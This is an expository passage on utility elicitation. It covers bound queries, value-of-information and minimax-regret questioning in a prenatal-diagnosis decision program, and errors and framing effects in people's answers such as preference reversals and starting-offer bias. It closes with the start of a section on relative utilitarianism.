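Suppose a treatment has a 0.8 chance of restoring full health and otherwise kills the patient. With death at 0 and full health at 1, its expected utility is 0.8, so the patient should accept it only if their current state has a utility below 0.8. The doctor can settle this with one question, by asking whether the patient prefers their current state to a 0.8 chance of full health and a 0.2 chance of death. If so, the doctor does not need to know whether the utility of that state is 0.85 or 0.95.

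In that case the question is the decision itself. One question can also be enough when it differs from the decision. The patient in the earlier example had to choose between a drug with an even chance of curing the illness and an operation that cures with probability 0.88 and otherwise kills. The drug is better for anyone who gives the illness a utility above 0.76, so the doctor can ask whether living with the illness is better than a gamble with a 0.76 chance of full health and a 0.24 chance of death. The answer shows which treatment is better for the patient, even though neither treatment offers that gamble.

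In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2012) call this kind of question a bound query because each answer puts an upper or lower bound on a utility. They consider it much easier than a full standard gamble, which they say is practically impossible to answer with confidence.

Bound queries can also measure a utility to any precision. If each question asks about the middle of the remaining range, k questions narrow the range to a width of 1/2^k. For the patient whose illness has a utility of 0.8, the first five questions would use probabilities of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, about 0.81 and about 0.78. The doctor would know that the utility is above 0.76 only after the fifth question, though a single question at 0.76 would have shown it. The later questions are also harder, since their probabilities are closer to the patient's point of indifference.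 Narrowing 70 utilities to a width of 1/32 would take 350 questions.

In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) gives two reasons not to elicit every utility on the scale. Some outcomes cannot happen in the situation at hand, so their utilities don't affect the choice. Others can happen, but knowing their utilities would improve the decision too little to justify the effort of asking.

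### The outcomes and the earlier patients

The program covers two tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis. Chorionic villus sampling is more accurate and can be done earlier in the pregnancy, but it is more likely to cause a miscarriage. The woman decides which test to have, if any, and then whether to end the pregnancy. A miscarriage or a termination may reduce her chance of conceiving again.

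Chajewska and colleagues describe each outcome by the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. These features combine into 108 outcomes. More than 70 remain after removing those that are impossible, extremely unlikely or absent from medical practice. One of the remaining outcomes is a miscarriage caused by amniocentesis, followed by an inability to conceive.

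Doctors often recommended tests to all women over 35 instead of asking about their preferences, which amounts to giving every woman the same utility function. Chajewska and colleagues analysed the decision and found that the best course depended considerably on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

An earlier program, from 1998, used a simpler version of the problem with 22 outcomes. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, gave a utility of 1 to a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which the woman knew throughout that the baby was unaffected. They gave 0 to the woman's own death, presuming that this is equally terrible for everyone. Like the health agencies' scale from dead to full health, this puts different people on one scale by assumption. The team then found the best strategy for each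 of 55 women whose utilities were on record. Of the 18 strategies the model allowed, only four were best for anyone. To pick one of these four for a new woman, the program asked her at most six questions, choosing each one based on her previous answers. For teenagers, the most important question was how bad it would be to skip the tests and have a child with Down's syndrome, while for women of 45, attitudes to miscarriage and abortion mattered more.

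The 2000 program works from a probability distribution rather than a set of branches drawn up in advance. It starts from the utilities of 51 pregnant women who had been considering prenatal diagnosis, and fits a bell curve to their values for each outcome. These curves are the prior, which is what the program assumes about a new woman before she answers any questions. With only 51 women, the team could not reliably estimate how utilities for different outcomes are correlated, so in the tests it treated them as independent. This is clearly unrealistic, as the team accepts, because a woman's feelings about one outcome that involves Down's syndrome probably predict her feelings about others. With a larger database, the program could use each answer to update its estimates for several outcomes.

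Another way to use earlier people's answers is to find the person whose preferences are most like the new person's. In *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013) measure how far apart two people are by the chance that they would rank two randomly chosen options differently. This works even if the two people answered different questions. The closest person's preferences then replace the new person's unknown ones until the new person says otherwise. But using one person's numbers gives no measure of their uncertainty, which the 2000 program needs to decide what to ask.

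### What a question is worth

At each step, the program finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the average of each unknown utility in place of its true value. It then works out how much each possible question would improve the decision. This is the question's value of information:

value = P(yes) × EU(best strategy after yes) + P(no) × EU(best strategy after no) − EU(best strategy now).

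In the choice between the drug and the operation, suppose the records suggest that a patient's utility for the illness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.75, so the drug's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, and the operation, at 0.88, is slightly better. The doctor can ask whether the patient would prefer the illness to a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. If p is 0.76, the patient says yes with probability 0.48. After a yes, the average utility of the illness is 0.88, which raises the drug's expected utility to 0.94. After a no, the operation remains best at 0.88. Asking the question therefore raises expected utility by 0.48 × 0.94 + 0.52 × 0.88 − 0.88, or about 0.029.

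| Probability of full health in the question | Chance of a yes | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 96% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.016 |
| 0.76 | 48% | 0.029 |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0.019 |

The question at 0.52 is worthless because neither answer would make the drug better than the operation. The question at 0.76 is worth the most because the two treatments are equally good at that utility. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question about an outcome always lies at a point where two strategies are equally good. The program therefore needs to check only a short list of probabilities instead of the whole range from 0 to 1. It also moves freely between outcomes, whereas an ordinary standard gamble stays with one outcome until the interviewer finds the point of indifference.

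The program stops asking questions when the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a threshold. To estimate this loss, it draws many possible utility functions from the remaining distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much worse the recommended strategy would be. In the example, recommending the operation would harm the 48% of patients whose utility is above 0.76. They would lose 0.06 on average, so the expected loss is 0.029. With a threshold of 0.03, the program would recommend the operation without asking any questions.

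This rule looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useless separately but valuable together. Chajewska and colleagues consider the full calculation intractable. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* that even the one-step version becomes too slow when there are many options. They study systems that recommend products from large catalogues, and they replace the search through separate questions with a smooth approximation that standard machine-learning methods can optimise.

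### How many questions the program saved

To test the program, Chajewska and colleagues divided the 51 women into five groups. They built the prior from four groups and treated the women in the fifth as new patients. They repeated the test for different ages of the mother, and the ranges in the table cover the results across those ages.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
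| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility lost | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The new program asked far fewer questions than the 1998 method. Its recommendations were about as good at the looser threshold and substantially better at the stricter one. It usually predicted a higher loss than actually occurred, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary.

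The looser threshold still seems too loose for medical use. On a scale from 0 to 1, losing 0.01 is as bad as swapping a 1% chance of the best outcome for a 1% chance of the worst. If the worst outcome is the woman's own death, as it was in 1998, the average loss at the looser threshold equals a 1–4% risk of dying. The stricter threshold reduces the loss considerably and still requires fewer than ten questions on average.

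In these tests, the researchers took the answers to the program's questions from utilities already on record instead of asking the women, so every answer was perfectly consistent. The results therefore show how many questions are needed when people make no mistakes. But Chajewska and colleagues give a reason to expect few mistakes. People answer most reliably when the probability in a question is far from their point of indifference, and the average distance was 0.41 in the program's first question, 0.21 in the second and 0.13 in the third.

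The recorded utilities may also be wrong. The team cites a finding that the result of a standard gamble depends on the order in which the interviewer offers the probabilities. If such a bias affected all 51 women, the prior would carry it over to every new patient, and testing the program on the same records could not reveal it.

### Guarding against the worst case

A woman may also be unlike any of the 51. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) proposes a method that can recommend a decision without a prior. The method starts with all utility functions between 0 and 1 and removes those that conflict with the person's answers, leaving the feasible set. If someone prefers an outcome to a 0.7 chance of the best one, the method removes every function that gives that outcome a utility below 0.7.

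The regret of an option d under a utility function u is the amount a person with that function would lose by taking d instead of the best option for them:

regret(d, u) = EU(best option for u) − EU(d).

The maximum regret of d is its largest regret under any function in the feasible set. The minimax regret rule recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the answers are correct, a person who chooses that option cannot lose more than its maximum regret.

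The drug may leave the patient ill, so the regret from choosing it is greatest when the illness has the lowest utility the answers allow. The regret from choosing the operation is greatest at the highest utility allowed. The table shows how the recommendation changes as the answers raise the lower limit.

| Possible utilities of the illness | Maximum regret of the drug | Maximum regret of the operation | Recommendation |
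|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Operation |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | Operation |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | Drug |
| 0.76 to 1 | 0 | 0.12 | Drug |

Once the patient's answer raises the limit to 0.7, the doctor could stop asking questions and recommend the drug, knowing that the patient would lose at most 0.03.

A Bayesian program, which starts from a prior like the one in the prenatal program, can give different advice from minimax regret on the same answers. Suppose a patient's answers place the utility of the illness between 0.5 and 1, and earlier patients in that range averaged 0.8. The Bayesian program recommends the drug, which has an expected utility of 0.90 against 0.88 for the operation. Minimax regret favours the operation, because a patient at 0.5 would lose 0.13 by taking the drug. If hardly any patient is near 0.5, choosing the operation protects almost no one and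 makes the typical patient worse off. But if the earlier patients came from a different population, the Bayesian advice may be wrong, and only this patient's answers limit the loss.

Minimax regret also depends on normalisation, even though it is applied to only one person. Suppose death has utility 0, full health has utility 1, and the illness has a utility between 0.55 and 1. The drug's maximum regret is then 0.105 and the operation's is 0.12, so the rule selects the drug. If death stays at 0 but the illness is fixed at 1 and full health varies instead, the drug's maximum regret rises to 0.19 while the operation's stays at 0.12, so the rule selects the operation. Each possible utility function still ranks the treatments as before. But the rule compares losses under one function with losses under another, much as if they belonged to different people, and that comparison depends on which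 two outcomes have fixed values. The Bayesian average has the same problem.

Wang and Boutilier tried several ways of choosing the next question. The most cautious was to ask the question that would reduce maximum regret the most if the person gave the less helpful answer. This performed very badly, because often no question was guaranteed to reduce maximum regret. In simulated auctions with three goods, the process stalled after at most five questions, with maximum regret still averaging 0.8.

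The best method weighted the two answers by how likely they were. The average guarantee was below 0.1 after 20 questions, and the actual loss was already below 0.1 after five. The method uses a prior only to choose questions, so a poor prior may mean asking more of them but does not weaken the guarantee. This seems the most attractive way to combine the two approaches when the records are few or come from elsewhere. However, the simulated bidders, like the 51 women, always answered in line with their utilities. Wang and Boutilier left inconsistent answers to future work.

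### When an answer is wrong

The feasible-set method does not allow for errors in a patient's answers. Suppose a patient prefers the illness to a 0.8 chance of full health, but later prefers a 0.7 chance of full health to the illness. The first answer requires the illness to have a utility of at least 0.8, and the second requires at most 0.7. No utility function satisfies both, so the feasible set is empty and the method cannot recommend anything.

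A single wrong answer usually goes undetected because it doesn't leave the feasible set empty. If the patient whose illness has a utility of 0.8 answers the question at 0.76 incorrectly, the feasible set excludes 0.8 from then on. The method recommends the operation and gives its maximum regret as zero. Since the decision appears settled, the doctor has no reason to ask again. An adaptive program also asks only the questions it needs, which removes the overlap between questions that would have exposed the mistake.

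Such slips are common. Chen and Liu cite 75–85% agreement when people face the same risky choice twice, which implies that they go against their own preference about one time in nine. At that rate, only 56% of five-question interviews would be free of mistakes, and only 35% of nine-question interviews.

The prenatal program should do better than this because its questions are further from the point of indifference. In the random utility model with a noise scale of 0.05, a woman would almost never answer wrongly at the first question's average distance of 0.41. The chance of a wrong answer rises to about 1.5% at a distance of 0.21 and 7% at 0.13.

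Mistakes are also most likely where they do the least harm, at least in a choice between two options. With the same noise, the patient at 0.8 would answer the question at 0.76 wrongly 31% of the time, but would lose only 0.02 by having the operation. A patient at 0.95 would lose 0.095, but would answer wrongly only 2% of the time. One wrong answer is therefore less serious than the false guarantee that comes with it.

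People may also give consistent answers about something they have imagined wrongly. Hui and Boutilier let people try both options, using a toolbar that suggests text styles in PowerPoint. For each question, a participant completed ten tasks with one fixed toolbar and ten with a random mixture of the best and worst toolbars. The researchers report that this helped people understand the gambles, though it took much longer than imagining them. Nobody can try a miscarriage or a termination before answering, so the prenatal program has to rely on how women expect to feel.

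### Estimating the utility and the error together

One remedy is to treat each answer as evidence instead of as a rule that excludes part of the scale. A Bayesian program can make utilities that disagree with an answer less likely without ruling them out. Chen and Liu use maximum-likelihood estimation, which doesn't need a prior. They look for the utility function and noise scale that together make the observed answers most probable.

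For each question k, let Z be 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second, and let D be the first option's expected utility minus the second's. Chen and Liu choose the utility function, which determines every D, and the noise scale σ to maximise

−Σ log(1 + exp(−Z × D / σ)),

where the sum runs over all the questions. An answer that goes against the utility function lowers this total, and lowers it more when the gap between the options is large. No single answer can rule a function out.

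The patient with the illness can again serve as an example. Suppose the doctor asks each of two questions ten times, mixed in with others. The patient prefers the illness to a 0.76 chance of full health seven times, and to a 0.90 chance only once. These answers contradict each other, so a feasible set would be empty. Under the model, the odds of preferring the illness are exp((u − p)/σ), where u is its utility and p is the chance of full health. The best fit therefore satisfies

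(u − 0.76) / σ = log(7/3) = 0.85 and (u − 0.90) / σ = log(1/9) = −2.20.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.14 / σ = 3.05, so σ is about 0.046 and u is about 0.80. These two estimates are more informative than a bound, because σ also shows how far to trust the patient's next reply. But they took 20 questions to obtain, and one error-free answer at 0.76 would have been enough for this decision.

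Chen and Liu's method is for amounts of money rather than separate health outcomes. They fix the utility of nothing at 0 and that of the largest amount at 1, and require the curve to rise, to get no steeper as the amount grows, and to have a limited slope. These restrictions reduce the number of answers needed to fit the curve. They also rule out a preference for risk, so the curve could not describe Mosteller and Nogee's risk-seeking Guardsmen. Chen and Liu also set a lower limit on σ, because otherwise the total would keep rising as σ approached zero if one utility function fitted every answer.

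They prove that the estimate comes close to the true curve as answers accumulate, provided the gambles are suitable, and their simulations support this. But the simulated person made independent errors of the kind the model assumes. A real patient who misunderstands a question may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the method would then estimate the wrong utility with little apparent noise.

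Other researchers have adapted feasible sets to people who often make mistakes. In *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Sauré and Vielma replace the flat-sided feasible set with an ellipsoid. They study questionnaires about products, where a full Bayesian update is often too slow to compute. The flat-sided version is still used elsewhere, including in a 2026 cutting-plane algorithm for heart transplant allocation.

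### When the person weights probabilities

Repeating questions does not help if the person consistently treats probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, examine the case where an investigator assumes expected utility when building the feasible set but the person follows prospect theory. The set can then exclude the person's true utility function even if they never answer a question by mistake.

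For example, Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 weights give a 0.76 chance a weight of 0.58. Ignoring loss aversion, a patient with these weights who gives the illness a utility of 0.7 would say that it is better than a 0.76 chance of full health, because 0.7 is more than 0.58. A program that assumes expected utility would infer that the patient's utility is above 0.76 and recommend the drug with a guarantee of no regret. But at the patient's true utility, the operation has the higher expected value, at 0.88 against 0.85. Every patient with these weights and a utility between 0.58 and 0.76 would get the same wrong guarantee. Their answers would not conflict, so no consistency check would find the problem.

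(The same patient would also choose the drug if left to decide alone, because the weights make the operation look riskier than it is. Calling the program's advice a mistake therefore assumes that people ought to choose by expected utility, which is what the critics of corrected health utilities dispute.)

Zhang and colleagues address this by estimating the utility function together with two weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses. Each answer rules out combinations of the three functions that do not fit it, and they choose the next question to shrink the remaining set as much as possible. They apply this method to calculating how much cash makes a risky financial position acceptable. In one example, the amount is 0.444 if the investigator assumes expected utility and 0.449 under the full theory. This error of about 1% is much smaller than the distortion in the patient's case.

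Their tests used artificial answers, and the basic method still assumes that answers are consistent, so they treat errors separately. A program that combined the remedies would have to learn a woman's utilities, her error rate and her probability weights, and five to nine yes/no answers are too few to determine all three. A prenatal program would have to take the error rate and the weights from earlier patients, as it already does for most of the utilities, but the 51 women's records contain only utilities.

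## Utility curves that change with the set of questions

The prenatal program picks its questions to save time, which assumes that the choice does not affect the utilities it measures. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015) challenged this assumption in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*. They gave two groups of students gambles over the same range of money but spaced the amounts differently, and the two groups' choices implied utility curves that bent in opposite directions. A team that included Stewart later reproduced the curves but undermined the original explanation. Older experiments on gambles, and newer ones on health, give firmer evidence that the question affects the answer.

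### The same range with different spacing

For the first experiment, Stewart and colleagues recruited 41 psychology undergraduates at the University of Warwick. Each student made 150 choices between a smaller chance of a larger prize and a larger chance of a smaller prize. The chances were always 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. One group, chosen at random, saw mostly small prizes: £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500. The other group saw the mirror image of this list: £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. Each student then played two randomly chosen gambles for real money, scaled down so that nobody could win more than £5.

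The researchers fitted a version of the random utility model to the choices. Suppose the safer gamble gives prize y with probability q and the riskier one gives prize x with probability p. The probability of choosing the safer gamble is then

P(safe) = b × [q × u(y)]^γ / (b × [q × u(y)]^γ + [p × u(x)]^γ),

where b is a general leaning towards safe options and γ measures how consistently people choose the better one. The fit found a separate utility for every prize, so it did not force the curve into any particular shape. Winning nothing had a utility of 0 and £500 had a utility of 1 for both groups.

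The curve for the students who saw mostly small prizes rose steeply and then flattened, as it does for people who avoid risk. The other group's curve bent the opposite way. The first group assigned a higher utility to £200 than the second group did to £310.

Two follow-up experiments replaced the mirror-image list with evenly spaced prizes up to £500, so that £100 and £200 appeared in both lists. One involved 56 undergraduates, and the other involved 124 people who made hypothetical choices online. In both, evenly spaced prizes gave a nearly straight curve, and £100 and £200 had higher utilities when most of the other prizes were small. The overall difference in curvature fell just short of statistical significance in the online experiment. Stewart and colleagues found similar shifts in probability weights when they changed the spacing of the probabilities, and in the value of delayed payments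 when they changed the spacing of the delays. They describe these effects as about as large as the differences between people.

### Judging an amount by its rank

Stewart and colleagues explain the curves with a theory called decision by sampling. According to the theory, people value an amount of money by comparing it with other amounts that come to mind, not by using a fixed scale. Its value is the share of those other amounts that it exceeds. If the others are $2, $5, $8 and $15, then $10 exceeds three of the four and has a value of 0.75. If they are $2, $15, $19 and $25, it exceeds only one and has a value of 0.25.

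In the list of mostly small prizes, £200 is larger than four of the other five, so its value is 0.8. In an evenly spaced list from £0 to £500, it is larger than only two of the other five, so its value is 0.4. Someone who judged prizes purely by rank would need more than an 80% chance of £500 to give up a sure £200 with the first list, but only more than a 40% chance with the second. Stewart and colleagues expected a smaller effect in practice, because people also remember amounts from outside the experiment.

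The theory could also explain why most people look cautious about money. Small payments are much more common than large ones in ordinary bank accounts, so people remember more amounts between £100 and £200 than between £900 and £1,000. Experimenters may add to this effect, because they tend to ask more questions where they expect the curve to change fastest, and on this theory the extra questions make it change faster there.

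If the theory were right, an investigator could change the shape of a person's utility curve by choosing which amounts to ask about. A doctor or a program could not then treat the curve as a fact about the person that holds for other decisions.

### Two curves from one person

*Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019) reports 14 new experiments and reanalyses five of the originals, with 1,880 participants in all. The seven economists and psychologists who worked on it, including Stewart, began with different degrees of commitment to the competing theories. Seven of the eight close replications produced the effect. Across all 19 experiments, changing the set of questions shifted the utility or probability weight of a comparable item by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

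The team then ran experiments in which rank could not produce the effect. Each participant faced unlabelled choices from both lists, shuffled together, so every prize had a single rank in the participant's mind. The researchers then separated the choices by list and fitted a utility curve to each set. The curves still differed by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.19 when separate groups saw the two lists.

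The team also compared choices directly, without fitting a curve. Twenty pairs of gambles appeared in both the mostly small and the evenly spaced versions. One pair offered an 80% chance of £100 or a 20% chance of £500. According to the rank theory, people should choose the £100 gamble more often when most prizes are small, because £100 is then the third-best prize instead of the worst. But across the 20 pairs, the odds of choosing the safer gamble were about 10% lower when most prizes were small.

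To find out where the curves came from, Alempaki and colleagues simulated 200 people with the same fixed utility curve who made random errors. When the errors were equally large in every choice, the fitting procedure recovered roughly the correct curve from either list. When the errors grew with the gap between the prizes, it produced a more strongly bent curve for the list of mostly small prizes, as in the real experiments. The fitted formula has no term for such errors, so the procedure fits them by changing the utilities. Simulated people who played safe when both prizes were large also produced a false difference between the two lists' curves.

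Alempaki and colleagues do not claim that real people choose in either of these ways, but their simulations show that a fixed utility curve can look unstable when the model of error is wrong. An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and treat preference as error. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, find that the noise term in a random utility model can absorb systematic behaviour that the fitted utility function cannot express.

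The original finding still matters for measurement, because an investigator who uses the standard formula will get different curves from different lists, and cannot assume that a curve from small sums will predict choices about large ones. A better model would in principle remove the problem, but Alempaki and colleagues admit that it may be hard to find.

### Testing everyone on the same choices

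One defence of the rank theory is that people in the earlier experiments had not seen enough amounts before making the choices that both groups shared. Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin (2025) tested this defence in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, using a design and analysis published in advance. Participants first made 60 choices, with mostly low amounts for one group and mostly high amounts for the other, over the same range. Both groups then made the same six choices. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of 728.

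The theory predicted that people who had seen mostly low amounts would take more risks in the six shared choices. They chose the riskier option 45% of the time, against 44% for the others. The analysis favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. Six choices are a narrow test, and Forsgren and colleagues ask independent laboratories to repeat it. However, the result agrees with the direct comparison in the joint study.

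They also question some of the earlier evidence for the theory. In one experiment, shoppers leaving a supermarket were more willing to choose a chance of £1.50 over a likelier £0.50 if they had just bought things priced between those amounts. Those prices raised the rank of £1.50, but they also placed it higher in the range of recent prices, so range alone may have affected the shoppers' choices. Stewart and colleagues cite an experiment in which doubling the range of possible prices doubled the amount that people would pay to avoid a series of electric shocks.

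### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports a much older result that does not depend on a fitted curve. In three experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose between bets in pairs, with one bet offering a likely win of a modest amount and the other a less likely win of a larger amount. They later put a price on each bet separately. Students who had chosen the likely win often put a higher price on the other bet. Psychologists and economists call this a preference reversal.

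Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with one student whose answers clearly show the conflict. The average payoffs in the table follow from the terms of the bets.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible win | 1,600 points (chance 11/36) | 400 points (chance 35/36) |
| Possible loss | 150 points (chance 25/36) | 100 points (chance 1/36) |
| Average payoff | 385 points | 386 points |
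| The student's three prices | 500, 650 and 550 | 400, 400 and 400 |
| Times chosen out of three | 0 | 3 |

If a price is the student's certainty equivalent for a bet, then even his lowest price for A implies that

EU(A) = u(500) > u(400) = EU(B).

But he chose B over A, which requires EU(B) to be larger than EU(A). No utility function can satisfy both conditions if more points are better than fewer. Probability weighting cannot explain his answers either, because the argument holds however the student values each bet. Random error is also an unlikely explanation, since he gave the same pattern of answers three times. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices.

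This conflict could cost him money. Acting on his own answers, he could pay 500 points for A, swap it for B, which he prefers, and then sell B for 400. He would have lost 100 points and own neither bet.

A stated price is a good measure of value only if the person has a reason to be honest. Someone used to bargaining might ask for more than a bet is worth to them. Many experimenters therefore use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in 1964. The person names the lowest price they would accept for a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as their price, the person sells the bet for that amount. Naming too high a price cannot raise the offer and may prevent a sale the person wanted.

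Grether and Plott tried to make the reversals disappear in 1979, but the effect survived their changes in method (Collins and James, 2015). *Preference Reversals* (2010) reports that the overall rate of reversals changed little when Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1973, and then Grether and Plott, introduced incentives. It also finds that the original pattern is inconsistent with people having stable preferences and making simple errors when they express them. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated the reversals with experienced gamblers playing for real money on a Las Vegas casino floor, so small stakes and inexperience with gambling do not seem to explain the effect.

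Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and then adjusting downwards for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the largest prize influences them less. The student's prices fit this account, since he priced the long shot at 30% to 69% above its average payoff but the likely win at only 4% above. This problem differs from the conflict between certainty and probability questions, because here direct choice contradicts certainty equivalents without anyone having to state a probability.

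### Starting offers and time horizons in health

The time trade-off also needs a starting point, the number of healthy years the interviewer offers first. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, measured the effect of this offer in an online study of 1,249 Norwegians. In the main experiment, 484 of them valued health states with ten healthy years, called lead time, added to the start of both lives. The researchers randomly set the first offer at 10 to 20 years of healthy life.

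The first offer should make no difference, but each extra year in it raised the average utility by 0.019, or 0.19 between the lowest and highest first offers. These figures exclude people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. With everyone included, the effect was about twice as large, at 0.037 per year and 0.37 from lowest to highest.

The other 765 people answered a version of the older British questions. For some, the first real trade was between the bad state and immediate death, and for the rest it was between ten years in the bad state and five years in full health. The average utility was −0.08 for those who started from death and 0.31 for those who started from five years. After exclusions, the averages were 0.28 and 0.36.

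The exclusions account for most of the difference between these two results. Augestad and colleagues excluded people who rated every state as no better than death, among others. Their rules removed 33% of those who started from death but 9% of those who started from five years. Since starting points were random, the first offer probably led some people to give the answers that got them excluded. The smaller estimates may therefore understate the effect, while the larger ones may overstate it because some people online may have accepted an early offer just to finish.

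The starting offer mainly moved the scores of all the health states up or down together, with little effect on their order or the distances between them. The shift still matters when dead stays at 0 and full health at 1, because higher scores for impaired states favour extending life over curing illness, as with NICE's new values. Only the gain from moving a patient between two impaired states stays the same. Augestad and colleagues do not know whether the effect is as large in face-to-face interviews, which the national value sets mostly rely on.

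The length of time in the question has a smaller effect. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) interviewed people in London about three states of osteoarthritis. In the second phase, 101 people valued each state over ten years and also over 20, 30, 40 or 50 years, whichever was closest to how much longer they expected to live.

| State and method | Ten years | Expected remaining life |
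|---|---|---|
| Mild, time trade-off | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Moderate, time trade-off | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Severe, time trade-off | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Severe, standard gamble | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The differences were significant for three of the four states, but not for the mild one. If a treatment costs £10,000 and gives a patient one more year of life with severe osteoarthritis, its cost per QALY is about £25,600 with the ten-year value and £30,300 with the value for the longer duration.

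People could give these time trade-off answers without any change in how they feel about the illness. Suppose someone gives a year with it 70% of the value of a healthy year, but counts each year 3% less than the one before. They would accept 6.7 healthy years instead of ten with the illness, which gives a utility of 0.67. They would accept 22.3 healthy years instead of 40 with the illness, which gives 0.56. The second utility is lower because the years they give up come at the end, and those years count for less when they are further away.

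This cannot explain the fall in the standard gamble, where the sure outcome and the full health offered by the gamble last equally long. Perhaps how bad people find each year in a state depends on how long the state lasts, whereas QALYs are calculated as if it did not.

An earlier Dutch study, *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* (Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues, 2007), also found that time trade-off values were generally lower over people's remaining life expectancy than over ten years. Across these two versions and a direct rating, the method explained only 1.6% of the variation in the answers, while the health states themselves explained 36.8%. Much of the rest came from people's personal habits in using the scale, such as giving low values to everything. But a national value set averages over many people, which partly cancels out these habits but not a shift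 that affects everyone in the same direction.

### What the answers are evidence of

One interpretation of these results is that people construct a preference when asked, rather than report a stored utility. Stewart and colleagues suggest that there may be no "true" curve to find. The later experiments weaken their particular theory, but preference reversals and starting offers still support the general view. If this view is right, an AI system's objective built from people's answers depends partly on the form of the questions. The designer should ask questions that resemble the decisions the system will make, such as asking for choices if it will choose between options and prices if it will buy and sell. The designer should also check whether another form of question would change what the system does.

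Another view is that people have stable preferences but need practice to express them. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets repeatedly in a second-price auction, in which the winner trades at the runner-up's price. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. On this view, a designer should let people practise, show them the consequences of their answers, and rely on their later answers.

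The auction is good evidence that reversals can fade, but weaker evidence that the later bids reveal what people wanted all along, because bidders may learn to follow the market price. Repetition alone was not enough, since Cox and Grether got different results by the fifth round when people priced bets individually. Many important decisions, such as whether to have a prenatal test, also offer no chance to practise.

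A change of context may also give people information that matters to their choice. Forsgren and colleagues described the same amounts and probabilities to some participants as gambles and to others as paid jobs. For the jobs, the probability was the chance that the client would approve the work and pay. Among people with little experience of the website, about 60% of choices between jobs went to the riskier option, compared with about 29% of choices between gambles. The description made much less difference to experienced workers. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people may have read the probabilities differently, since a worker can normally improve the chance of payment by doing a job carefully. The instructions said that the approval rates already excluded avoidable rejections, but newcomers may not have believed or absorbed this.

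If so, the newcomers were not inconsistent, because a job and a gamble were different options to them. An objective that recorded only amounts and probabilities would leave out the reason for their choices, and a system using it would give bad advice about either the job or the gamble. The designer would have to describe outcomes in enough detail that "$4 for a job I can do well" and "$4 from a lottery" could have different values. The same applies to 10 and 40 years of pain.

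But a designer who adds enough detail can explain away any inconsistency this way. A first offer of 13 healthy years tells a person nothing about an illness, and including it in the description of the outcome would only preserve the error. A designer could reasonably ask whether people would want the feature to count once they knew it had affected them. Most would probably say that the length of an illness should count and that the interviewer's first offer should not. This test doesn't settle the case of the student with the two bets, who knew that he had chosen one and priced the other higher, and was satisfied with both answers. A program acting for him would have to follow either his prices or his choices, and he said nothing to indicate which.

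## Putting different people's utilities on one scale: relative utilitarianism

A program that acts for several people needs an accurate utility scale for each of them, and it also has to decide how large one person's unit is compared with another's. For a single person, the zero and the unit can be chosen freely without changing any decision, but when the program adds utilities across people, the choice of units can change which option has the highest total. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds the utilities. Economists have derived this rule from attractive axioms. However, its results depend on options that nobody would choose, and rival rules that look equally fair give different answers.

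### Two people and four options

Suppose two people must jointly choose one of four options, and standard gambles have produced these utilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

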